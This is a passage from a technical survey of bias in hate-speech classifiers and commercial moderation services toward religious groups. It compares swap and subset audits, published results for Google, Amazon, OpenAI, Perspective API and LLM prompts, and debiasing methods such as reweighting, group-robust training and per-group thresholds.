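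Finally, no swap test measures how often errors occur in real traffic. About 77% of the 421 shared templates are hateful, and a slur counts as much as an everyday remark, however often each appears on a platform. So a miss rate 8.3 points higher for one group on HateCheck does not mean that a platform would miss 8.3 points more of the hateful posts about that group.

### Reporting subset and swap results together

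Subset and swap tests answer different questions, so an auditor should publish both and not average them. Where possible, the best way to connect them is to swap names in the subset itself. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts about Muslims and 4% of harmless posts about Christians. The auditor takes the posts about Muslims that would still make sense about Christians, changes the name and runs them again. If the rate falls to 7%, the gap of 6 points splits in two:

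effect of the name = 10% − 7% = 3 points

effect of the content = 7% − 4% = 3 points

To keep the comparison fair, the 10% must come from the same swappable posts as the 7%. The auditor should also put "Muslim" into the posts about Christians. The two directions can give different results, for example if the name matters only in angry posts, and in that case the auditor should report both. The auditor should also report the share of posts that could not be swapped. If that share is 60%, the split describes only 40% of the subset.

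When the results disagree, the likely explanations depend on which test shows the gap:

| Gap between subsets | Gap in the swap test | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The name contributes, perhaps along with the content | Estimate the size of each effect |
| Yes | No | The content differs, or the swap sentences are too simple | Read the errors and look for quotations, news reports and coded language |
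| No | Yes | Easier content hides the effect of the name | Compare posts of the same kind |
| No | No | No difference found in the texts tested | Check the intervals, and the error rates that all groups share |

A gap between subsets still matters if the swap test detects no effect from the group's name. A Jewish user loses a post whether it was removed for containing the word "Jewish" or for quoting an insult, but the two problems need different remedies. Training on swapped sentences may reduce the effect of a name, but it would not help a classifier that cannot recognise a quotation.

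## What audits of moderation systems have found about religious groups

Hartmann and colleagues ran both subset tests and swap tests on five commercial services, and for one service the two tests gave conflicting results for Muslims. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective API. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent them more than five million queries. They ran both tests in spring and again in early summer, and the results were consistent between the two rounds.

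### Muslims and Jews on five commercial services

The texts came from Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of real posts that often imply stereotypes without stating them. For each of eight groups, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Jews and Muslims were the only religious groups, so the subset tests can compare texts about Muslims with texts about women, but not with texts about Christians.

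For individual groups, the paper mostly reports pinned AUC, which combines over-flagging and under-flagging in one number. Each cell below lists the values for Jews, Muslims and women, in that order. There are no group results for the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.86 |
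| Google | 0.58 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.42 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.76 |
| Microsoft | 0.67 / 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.61 / 0.71 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Perspective API | 0.93 / 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.90 |

On Civil Comments, all five services did worse for Jews and Muslims than for women, but on HateXplain, three of the five did slightly or clearly better for them. The group a service handles worst therefore depends on the corpus, and site owners would have to judge which corpus most resembles their site's posts.

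The table provides little evidence about whether Muslims or Jews fare worse. Apart from Google's results on HateXplain, the values for the two groups differ by at most 0.05, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The ToxiGen subset has only 400 texts about Jews and 820 about Muslims. The HateXplain sample size is unclear because the paper lists 50,000 texts in one place, more than twice the size of the corpus, and 1,748 for the group tests in another.

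### Why Google's results conflict

Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews toxic, although only 200 were hateful. It therefore flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, or 92.5%, compared with 39.1% of harmless texts across ToxiGen as a whole. Hartmann and colleagues name disabled people as the other badly affected group in this corpus and report a false positive rate as high as 99%.

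The subset results for Muslims were almost as poor. The pinned AUC was 0.50 on ToxiGen, which is no better than chance, and 0.42 on HateXplain, which is worse. Yet when the researchers replaced Muslim terms with Christian ones, they did not find the large bias against Muslims that they had expected Google's system to show. They suggest that other words in the texts, such as "Islam" or indirect references to Muslims, may have caused the false alarms.

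"Islam" is a weak candidate because it was among the swapped terms, paired with "Christianity". The swap test may still have missed the word's effect. Half of the test used short template sentences, which, judging by their number, seem to have included only one Muslim term. The other half used sentences from HateXplain, where only about 124 harmless sentences contained Muslim terms.

Both results could also come from how the scores were calculated. Google's service returns scores for sixteen categories. Some describe harm, such as "Toxic", "Insult" and "Derogatory", while others describe only a topic, such as "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Politics". Hartmann and colleagues selected the categories that best matched each corpus and used the highest score among them. If "Religion & belief" was one of these, a harmless text about Judaism would score high just because it was about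 religion. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" would not change the topic, so the swap test would show no difference.

This would also explain why disabled people were the other badly affected group, since harmless texts about them often concern health. It also fits the words that contributed most to Google's false alarms, which included "tax", "weapon", "christians" and "hindu". A system that detects financial topics would be likely to flag "tax", even though the word has little to do with hatred.

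Some evidence against this explanation comes from *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, in which Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer report that Google's over-flagging persisted when they tried different combinations of categories. They add that they cannot entirely rule out an error of their own. Rerunning the 400 texts and recording each category separately would settle whether the explanation is correct. Until someone does that, the 385 flags are weak evidence that Google's toxicity score itself is biased against Jews, though they are good evidence that a customer can configure the service very badly.

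### The other four services

Amazon Comprehend showed the strongest bias in the swap test, affecting Muslim terms as well as Jewish ones. The difference disappeared in hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the generally smaller effects in hateful text to the upper limit on scores, since a score already close to 1 cannot rise much further.

Amazon nevertheless had some of the best subset results on Civil Comments. These findings are compatible because AUC misses small shifts in scores. The results may also overstate how well Amazon's system works. Its performance on this corpus was near-perfect, and the earlier version of the audit suggests this is probably because Amazon trained on it.

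OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in the swap test, but its reported error rates on ToxiGen appear inconsistent with its reported accuracy. The paper gives a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2%, the lowest false negative rate of the five services. On a balanced set, those rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70.3%. The earlier version lists 33.2% and 56.0%, which imply about 55%. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% would match the published accuracy almost exactly, so a misplaced decimal point may have carried over from one version to the next. If so, OpenAI's service missed more than half of the mostly implicit hatred in ToxiGen, slightly more than Amazon's (51.9%).

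To find out which words caused mistakes, the researchers masked words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. "Muslim" and "christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen, and "jews" was among the top five on HateXplain. For Microsoft, the lists included "holy" and "arabic". Because the analysis covered only misclassified texts, it cannot show how often these words appear in texts the services classified correctly.

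Some of the services' apparent mistakes were labelling errors, which make them look worse than they are. When the researchers read a sample of false alarms, they judged 13% of Perspective API's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful. They also judged 7% to 12% of each service's misses to be harmless.

The results are more than two years old. Perspective API is about to close, and OpenAI has replaced the model that Hartmann and colleagues tested. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose when they built their models, so it is hard to tell whether the 2024 findings apply to the current versions. Customers should check that a service is still on sale and repeat the test on a few hundred of their own texts.

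### Seven systems and identical sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how different systems scored the same sentences. They tested the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hostile phrase, as in "Some ___ are criminals". Most also contain one of 70 incitements, ranging from vague calls to action to explicit calls for violence. There are 7,668 hateful sentences per group and 958,500 in total. The researchers added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences, such as "All ___ are great people", to test for false alarms.

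The list of groups contains thirteen entries for religion:

- Christians, Catholics, Protestants, Lutherans, Evangelicals, Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses
- Jews, and an antisemitic slur
- Muslims
- Hindus
- atheists and agnostics

Sikhs and Buddhists are missing.

The researchers used a short prompt to have the general language models rate the text from 1 to 10 and indicate whether it needed flagging. The prompt did not define hate speech. In a preliminary test of ten prompts, each model's answers were very similar across prompts, so the differences between models probably do not come from the wording.

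On hateful sentences about all groups, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For Christians, the paper gives these averages:

| System | Average score for hateful sentences about Christians |
|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 |

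The gap between the systems' highest and lowest scores was 0.382 for Christians and 0.429 for all groups together. A summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, highlights how widely the systems varied on Christians, but most of that variation seems to come from some systems giving higher scores to everything. OpenAI's moderation service may be an exception, because its average for Christians was at least 0.1 higher than its average for all groups.

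A system with a lower average score does not necessarily miss more hatred, because the scores measure different things. Perspective API's score is a probability, while the general models rated severity, with 5 defined as moderate and 10 as extreme. A low score from GPT-4o for "Some Christians are too sensitive" could therefore reflect mild hostility rather than uncertainty about whether the sentence is hostile.

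The systems also began flagging texts at different scores. OpenAI's moderation service did so above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. The general models had no fixed threshold, and the score at which they began to flag texts depended on the group. Mistral Large flagged statements about Christians from about 0.4 but statements about Asians only from about 0.5, a difference that an auditor who looked only at its scores would miss.

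The average score for religion was 0.737, lower than for sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769) but well above political ideology (0.557). The categories are not quite comparable because they contain different numbers of slurs, which raise the scores. The paper's text gives no separate figures for Muslims, Jews, Hindus or atheists, so readers cannot tell from it whether any system protected one of these groups less than another.

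False alarms were rare in this test. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems had an average score below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective API averaged around 0.1, which is far below Mistral's threshold. But sentences like "All Hindus are great people" are among the easiest harmless sentences to classify, so these low scores do not show how the systems would treat a news report about religious violence.

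The systems disagreed more about positive sentences that contained slurs. Those with the antisemitic slur had an average score of 0.526 across the systems, compared with 0.616 for those with the most severe anti-Black slur. A high score for such a sentence is a false alarm only if the auditor's definition does not count the slur itself as hateful.

### Language models and antisemitism

Researchers have studied the detection of antisemitism in more depth than the detection of hatred towards other religious groups. According to Hartmann and colleagues, an earlier study by Mihaljević and Steffen found that Perspective API could recognise antisemitism only at a very basic level, had difficulty with implicit forms, and often flagged text that argued against antisemitism.

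General language models might do better, since a user can give them a definition and ask them to consider the context. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested this with eight open models from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama, QwQ and DeepSeek families. They used 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism from 2019 to 2023. Human annotators using the IHRA definition had labelled 1,953 of the tweets (17%) antisemitic.

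The researchers compared five prompts:

1. A simple question about whether the post is antisemitic, without a definition.
2. The same task with the core IHRA definition.
3. The core definition plus the IHRA's examples.
4. The definition and examples, plus the instruction "Let's think step by step".
5. The definition and examples, plus a guide to the steps a human annotator might take.

The guide has the model break the post down and check it for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting. The model then classifies whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compares the post with the IHRA text, and classifies the author's overall stance towards Jews.

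Adding the examples to the core definition did not reliably help, and it made Llama 8B and Mistral 24B less accurate. The guide worked better. It raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 over the "step by step" prompt for every model that was tested by running each prompt 30 times and taking the majority verdict. The questions about sarcasm and the author's purpose and stance helped most. The step that compares the post with the IHRA text seems to have helped least, and most models may even have done better without it.

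The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 664 of the 1,953 antisemitic tweets and wrongly flag about 664 of the 9,362 harmless ones, or 7%. Flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 0.29, so the model learned something from the text. But a platform could not safely leave moderation decisions to it.

Patel and colleagues also read 260 tweets that all eight models had classified wrongly. The main causes of error were offensive language, tone or stereotypes (28%), quotations and news reports (25%), and opinions (21%). Most false alarms were in the first category. For example, all the models flagged a tweet accusing Israel of using its weapons for genocide, although the annotators had labelled it not antisemitic. Models also reacted to a typo that turned "likes" into a slur, and to the name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

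Most of the shared misses involved quotations or news reports. Some may have occurred because the models received only the text, while annotators could also open links, images and replies. In several cases, the models' explanations included requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that it was necessary.

Some models also refused to answer or gave unusable answers, as Gemma 12B did for about 15% of posts. To compare all eight models on the same tweets, the researchers had to drop about a quarter of the collection. A platform cannot skip such posts, so an auditor should report how many go unanswered and what happens to them.

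These figures measure only how well models detect antisemitism, with no other religion for comparison. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark in which almost all models had an accuracy gap of 10% in detecting toxicity towards Jews. The eight models they tested themselves are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Halevy and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on a related task, recognising antisemitic incidents such as vandalism, threats and assaults in written reports. Their two main datasets, with 4,410 and 4,522 reports, contain only antisemitic incidents, so to check for false alarms they had to write a further set that included harmless events involving Jews.

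Definitions in the prompt helped most with incidents of speech, such as old antisemitic myths, while worked examples helped most with physical acts. GPT-4o did better than the small model, but Halevy and colleagues conclude that both need substantial improvement before monitoring groups can rely on them.

These results do not apply directly to moderation. In one example, Perspective API gives a low score to a neutral report of antisemitic vandalism at a synagogue. The low score is a failure if the aim is to find antisemitic incidents, but it is correct for moderation because the report is not hate speech.

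### What outsiders can learn about platforms' own systems

An auditor can send a commercial moderation service 400 labelled texts and count the errors, but large platforms mostly use their own systems, which outsiders cannot query. Outsiders also cannot see the posts that these systems removed, rightly or wrongly, so they cannot work out the error rates. If a monitoring group finds 300 antisemitic posts still online, the platform may have removed 700 others and missed 30%, or removed 29,700 and missed 1%.

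The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial solution. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large platforms. That right does not cover every company that supplies moderation tools. For example, Google must provide access, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective API, does not have to.

In 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of how the company handled posts about the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of users, and had left up more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

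The difference between Arabic and Hebrew moderation is weak evidence of bias against Muslims or in favour of Jews, because language is a poor proxy for religion. Most Muslims do not speak Arabic as their first language, and many Arabic speakers are Christian or Druze. Many Jews do not post in Hebrew, and some Hebrew speakers are Muslim. A post's language is also a better guide to who wrote it than to whom it attacks. Missed hate speech in Hebrew may target Arabs, and missed hate speech in Arabic may target Jews.

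A classifier can treat posts about different religions unequally even if it reacts only to the language they are written in. Suppose it wrongly flags 6% of harmless Arabic posts and 2% of harmless English ones, whatever they are about. If 60% of the harmless posts about Muslims are in Arabic but only 10% of those about Christians are, and the rest are in English, the false positive rates are 4.4% for posts about Muslims and 2.4% for posts about Christians. The gap harms Muslims, but the remedy is a better Arabic classifier. An auditor has to compare religions within each language to tell whether the classifier is reacting to the language or the religion.

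The need for such checks is growing. Meta reportedly plans to have language models handle most content and advertising review by the end of the year (MediaPost, *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review*, 2026). The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* warns of such models' inherent biases and invented information. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wants companies to regularly audit their systems' actual performance and use the results to retrain them.

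On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research that will lead to industry-wide guidance in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). In response to the Board's request for public comments, CyberWell (2026) argues that language models will have trouble with coded language, manipulated spelling, and humour or disclaimers that disguise hatred. For example, some users replace "Jews" with a juice box emoji because "juice" sounds similar.

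The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes further examples from the submission. In one, some Arabic posts have altered letters or dots between words. In another, commenters on a news post about the murder of Israeli embassy workers praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy", which a system that processes each comment in isolation may not interpret correctly.

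CyberWell campaigns against antisemitism and chose these examples to illustrate its case, so they do not show how common such failures are. They also include only hateful posts that moderation missed. They could still help an auditor write test cases, if each case is paired with a harmless counterpart, such as a juice box emoji in a post about a packed lunch.

Meta could measure both kinds of error itself. It would need to take random samples of removed posts and posts left online, and have annotators record which religions each post mentions and whether it is hateful. It could publish the error rates for each religion without releasing the posts.

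### Findings by religion

The table lists the main results, including some from the classifiers and test suites described earlier. None of these studies reports a commercial moderation service's error rate for Sikhs, Buddhists or atheists.

| Group | System and data | Year | Type of error | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Amazon Comprehend; swapped terms | 2024 | Over-flagging | Harmless sentences scored higher than with Christian terms (Hartmann and colleagues) |
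| Muslims | Google text moderation; ToxiGen | 2024 | Both combined | Pinned AUC of 0.50; topic categories may be the cause (Hartmann and colleagues) |
| Muslims | DistilBERT; Civil Comments | 2026 | Over-flagging | BPSN AUC of 0.823, against 0.912 for Christians (Surana) |
| Muslims | Four prompted models; HateCheck | 2026 | Under-flagging | No significant excess of missed hatred (Wang and Song) |
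| Jews | Google text moderation; ToxiGen | 2024 | Over-flagging | At least 185 of 200 harmless texts flagged; same doubt as for Muslims (Hartmann and colleagues) |
| Jews | Amazon Comprehend; swapped terms, HateXplain and ToxiGen | 2024 | Both | Higher scores for harmless sentences; missed some slurs (Hartmann and colleagues) |
| Jews | Llama 3.1 70B; tweets about Jews and Israel | 2025 | Both combined | F1 of 0.66 with the best prompt (Patel and colleagues) |
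| Christians | Six systems; template sentences | 2025 | Scores only | Averages from 0.588 to 0.970 for hateful sentences (Fasching and Lelkes) |
| Hindus | Google text moderation; ToxiGen | 2024 | Over-flagging | "Hindu" contributed to false alarms; no error rate (Hartmann and colleagues) |
| Hindus | Five fine-tuned models; SGHateCheck | 2024 | Both combined | Average F1 of 0.46, against 0.53 for Muslims (Ng and colleagues) |
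| Buddhists | Five fine-tuned models; SGHateCheck | 2024 | Both combined | Average F1 of 0.44 (Ng and colleagues) |
| Sikhs | Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments; template sentences | 2017 | Over-flagging | One of the highest false positive rates among the terms tested (Dixon and colleagues) |
| Atheists | Seven systems; template sentences | 2025 | None reported | Tested, but no separate figure in the text (Fasching and Lelkes) |

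## Training on one group's data and other attempts to correct bias

If training on a mixed corpus leads to uneven errors, one remedy is to train a separate classifier for each religion. A classifier trained only on texts about Muslims would learn the stereotypes and slurs used against Muslims. If its harmless training texts also mentioned Muslims, a mention of Muslims would no longer be a clue to hatred. But each classifier would have much less data to learn from and would probably do badly on hatred of other groups. A platform would also need to know which group a post is about before choosing a classifier.

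This last problem can cancel out the benefit. Suppose 100 hateful posts attack Muslims, and a mixed classifier catches 80 of them. A target-prediction model recognises 80 of the 100 as being about Muslims and passes them to the specialist, which catches 76 of these, where the mixed classifier would have caught 70. The total rises to 86 if the mixed classifier checks the other 20 posts and catches 10, but falls to 76 if nothing checks them.

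### Training on one group and testing on another

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, measured how well a classifier trained on hate speech against one group detects hate speech against another. They combined four English datasets with target labels (Civil Comments, HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus) and built a corpus for each of ten groups. Each corpus contained the same number of hateful texts from every dataset, so that differences between datasets would not be mistaken for differences between groups. Hateful texts made up 30% of each corpus. The researchers used 60% of the texts for training and 40% for testing. The training sets had 13,712 texts for Muslims and Arabs, 5,080 for Jews and 1,816 for Christians.

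The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT on each corpus, tested it on all ten and averaged the results of five runs. F1 often fell from above 0.70 when the training and test groups matched to below 0.40 when they did not. On a test set that is 30% hateful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.46, and an F1 below 0.40 means that the classifier missed more than 40% of the hateful text, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones.

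The words most typical of each corpus help explain this. They included "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, "oven" and "gas" for Jews, and "priest" for Christians. Learning to associate "terrorist" and "bomb" with hate speech does not help a classifier recognize hate speech that uses "oven" and "gas".

Performance fell less when the groups targeted in the training and test data were similar. Yoder and colleagues merged the corpora into three categories: religion, race or ethnicity, and gender or sexuality. When they trained a classifier on one category and tested it on another, F1 fell by almost half in the worst cases. Classifiers trained on hatred based on religion or race did especially badly on hatred based on gender or sexuality. They did better when trained on religion and tested on race, or the reverse, perhaps because people who attack Muslims or Jews often treat them as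 an ethnic group. A developer with few texts about Sikhs might therefore benefit more from texts about other religious and ethnic groups than from sexist texts, although the study did not test Sikhs.

Yoder and colleagues also divided the targets of hatred by social power, into dominant groups (such as white people, men and Christians) and marginalised ones. Classifiers trained on one side and tested on the other lost less performance than those tested across demographic categories, particularly when trained on hatred of marginalised groups. The classifier for marginalised groups had 168,904 training texts, against 7,952 for the other, so quantity may have helped. In a second experiment, the researchers removed hatred of dominant groups from seven datasets. Performance improved significantly on two of them, but removing a comparable set of other groups also improved it on two. These results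 give developers no good reason to remove attacks on Christians from a mixed corpus.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the differences between groups. The harmless texts in each corpus either had no recorded target or concerned the same group as the hateful ones. If most had no target, the word "Muslim" still strongly predicted hatred, and the classifier may have missed attacks on women because they did not mention Muslims. The researchers also duplicated some hateful texts when a dataset had too few. If they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies may have appeared in both and raised the scores for matching groups.

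The study also had no classifier trained on all the groups together, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained on one group's data beats one trained on a mix. It does show that data about one group is a poor substitute for data about another.

### Specialists against mixed classifiers

Two later studies do include mixed classifiers, which generally did better in both but also had much more training data. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on Civil Comments. One version of each model used only comments about Christians, Jews and Muslims, and the other added comments about race and gender. They tested both versions on 1,000 comments about each religion.

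| | BERT, religion only | BERT, combined | RoBERTa, religion only | RoBERTa, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 6,300 | 22,300 | 6,300 | 22,300 |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 87.4% | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| False positive disparity | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| False negative disparity | 30.9 | 23.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

Disparity here means the sum of each religion's distance from the average of the three, in percentage points. The combined models were more accurate, but their false positive rates differed slightly more between religions.

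The false negative figures are uncertain. If about 10% of the test comments are toxic, there are only about 100 toxic comments per religion. Even if the true miss rate were 50% for all three religions, chance alone would produce a disparity of about 10, so the differences between the models may mean little.

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write hateful and positive statements about 34 groups in the voices of thousands of invented characters. For groups that existing classifiers detect poorly, training on all 34 groups worked better than training only on the group in question. This may be partly because the full training set is much larger, with 67,000 texts compared with about 2,000 for each group. Better evidence for mixed training comes from separate experiments, in which they report that covering more groups helps beyond the effect of having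 more data. The poorly detected groups may also include few religions, since religion was Llama Guard 3's best category when the researchers tested it.

In *Same Same, But Different*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model on Civil Comments with layers shared by all groups and a separate branch for each group. Earlier designs of this kind would treat "I hate Muslims" as a non-toxic example for the Christian branch, which could teach that branch that "I hate" is harmless. The new design leaves such texts out of the Christian branch's training. The researchers report that it caught more toxic comments, especially about the minority group, at similar overall accuracy. If accuracy stays the same and misses fall, false alarms must rise by the same number, so the method does not necessarily reduce over-flagging.

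### What a fair comparison would need

A researcher could train four classifiers to separate the effect of specialising from the effect of having less data. The numbers are only an example.

| Classifier | Training texts |
|---|---|
| Muslim only | 3,000 about Muslims |
| Mixed, same size | 3,000 drawn from the whole corpus |
| Mixed, full size | 30,000, including the 3,000 about Muslims |
| Mixed, then specialised | The same 30,000, followed by further training on the 3,000 about Muslims |

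Comparing the first two shows whether specialising helps when the amount of data is equal. Comparing the first with the third shows what a developer who already has 30,000 texts would gain or lose. The fourth may combine the advantages of both, but the further training could make it worse at detecting hatred of other groups.

All four classifiers should be trained on the same share of hateful texts, since a classifier trained on a larger share tends to flag more posts. The researcher should test them on the same posts, some about Muslims and some about other groups, and report the rates of both false positives and false negatives. It also helps to set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 5% of harmless posts about Muslims, and then compare how many hateful posts each one misses. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

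### Groups missing from the training data

No developer can collect thousands of texts about every religion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, tried to reduce bias for groups that do not appear in the training data at all. Their method, GetFair, works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the post into a list of numbers.
2. A filter chosen for the group in the post changes those numbers.
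3. A second model tries to guess the group from the result. Training adjusts the filter to make this guess fail, which removes traces of the group.
4. A classifier uses the filtered numbers to decide whether the post is hateful.

GetFair generates a filter for an unseen group from the group's name. It uses word embeddings, which represent words with related meanings by similar numbers, so the filter for "Muslim" should resemble those for related groups.

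In one test, the researchers trained GetFair on comments about seven groups, including Christians and Jews, and tested it on comments about Muslims and white people. Its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for the best of five other bias-reduction methods. On average, each group's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points, and its false negative rate by 0.9.

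These small differences mainly show that GetFair treats Muslims and white people alike, not that it treats Muslims as well as Christians. Both Muslims and white people may be over-flagged. In Surana's baseline, both groups had much lower BPSN AUCs than Christians. The published comparison lacks a classifier without any correction, so readers cannot tell how much GetFair reduced bias or how much accuracy it lost. GetFair also requires information about which group a post targets. The researchers used human labels for this, which a platform would have to replace with a target-prediction model.

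A classifier may fail on a new group because its training data lacked the group's name or the insults used against it. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents a benchmark that separates these causes. One test combines unseen targets with threats and comparisons seen in training, another does the reverse, and in a third both are unseen.

### Giving small groups more weight

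Instead of collecting more data, a developer can change how much each text counts in training. In Surana's reweighting method, each comment's weight is:

weight = N ÷ (G × n)

N is the number of training comments, G is the number of sets they are divided into, and n is the size of the comment's own set. Toxic comments about Muslims form one set and harmless ones another. For example, with 160,000 comments in 18 sets, each of 300 toxic comments about Muslims would have a weight of about 30, each of 1,700 harmless ones about 5, and each of 135,000 harmless background comments 0.07. Capping weights at 50 keeps a few rare comments from dominating the training.

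Every set then has the same total weight, so toxic comments make up half of the total for both Muslims and the background. By the earlier formula for a name's weight, the word "Muslim" should stop being a clue to toxicity.

Group-robust training adjusts the weights while the model learns. After each batch of comments, it multiplies a set's weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss measures how badly the model did on that set and η controls how fast the weights change. With η at 0.001, as in this study, a loss of 0.7 raises the weight by 0.07% and a loss of 0.2 by 0.02%. Over thousands of batches, the sets with the worst results should count for more.

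| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| BPSN AUC, Jews | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 |
| BPSN AUC, Christians | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| BNSP AUC, Christians | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Error gap, Muslims | 9.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Harmless comments about Muslims scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
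| Harmless comments about Muslims scoring above 0.99 | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Expected calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |

Reweighting improved the BPSN AUC for all three religions, so harmless comments about them were less likely to score higher than toxic background comments. But the BNSP AUC for Christians fell. The chance that a toxic comment about Christians scores below a harmless background comment rose from 5% to 17%, which suggests more under-flagging. The study has no BNSP AUC for Muslims or Jews, so the correction may have reduced false alarms about Muslims while causing the model to miss more abuse of them.

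Reweighting also lowered the average score of harmless comments about Muslims from 0.147 to 0.082, but it raised the share scoring above 0.99 from zero to 2.5%. The percentages imply about 200 harmless comments, so 2.5% is only about five, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The same pattern appeared for comments about white people and gay people, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.99 would have removed none of the harmless comments about Muslims before the correction and about five after it.

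Neither method improved the subgroup AUC. They changed how comments about Muslims rank against other comments without making the model better at recognising hatred of Muslims.

The study is a weak test of group-robust training because background comments still held 83% of the weight. Surana had lowered η to keep training stable. A version that moved more weight to the small groups might have given different results.

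### Separate thresholds and human review

Instead of retraining a classifier, a developer can set a different threshold for each group. Surana chose thresholds on one set of comments to bring each group's error rate as close as possible to the background's, then applied them to the test set. The gap for Christians fell from 3.8 to 3.0 points, but the gap for Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2.

Surana attributes this to a few harmless comments with scores so extreme that no sensible threshold can separate them from toxic ones. That explanation does not fit the ordinary model well, since only about one harmless comment about Muslims scored above 0.9. The increase is about five of the 247 comments, so the threshold may have suited the first sample better than the second.

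Closing the error gap was also a questionable aim, because the gap combines false positives and false negatives. A platform could close it by choosing a threshold that misses more abuse. It would be clearer to choose thresholds that equalise the false positive rate across groups and report how the false negative rate changes. Even then, the platform would have to identify the group in each post and justify applying different thresholds to different religions.

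Sending uncertain comments to moderators worked better with the ordinary model. As described earlier, setting aside the 10% of comments with the least confident predictions cut the error gap for Muslims to 2.2 points. It also cut the overall error rate on the remaining comments from 5.35% to 2.41%. But on a site with a million comments a day, moderators would have to review 100,000 of them. If comments about Muslims are uncertain more often, they will also wait longer for a decision.

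How well it works to set aside low-confidence comments depends on how the developer trained the model. It worked less well after reweighting. After group-robust training, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as more were set aside, because the model's confidence no longer predicted which decisions were right. A developer who combined group-robust training with setting comments aside could end up with more errors than before.

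### Training on swapped sentences

Swapping group names can produce training data as well as test sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* took 2,649 Dutch posts that contained one of 85 terms for social groups and replaced the terms in four ways. Two methods used a language model, one used word lists, and one kept a replacement only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. The new posts kept the original labels. The researchers then trained a Dutch version of BERT on each collection.

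They tested the models on 17 harmless and 17 toxic phrases, such as "hug ___" and "destroy ___", with each term filling the blank in turn. The table shows how much the verdict changed when one religious term replaced another. Lower values are better, and the scores appear to be the share of swaps that changed the verdict.

| Training data | Harmless phrases | Toxic phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.38 | 0.02 |
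| Language model, free choice of terms | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Most probable replacements | 0.00 | 0.22 |
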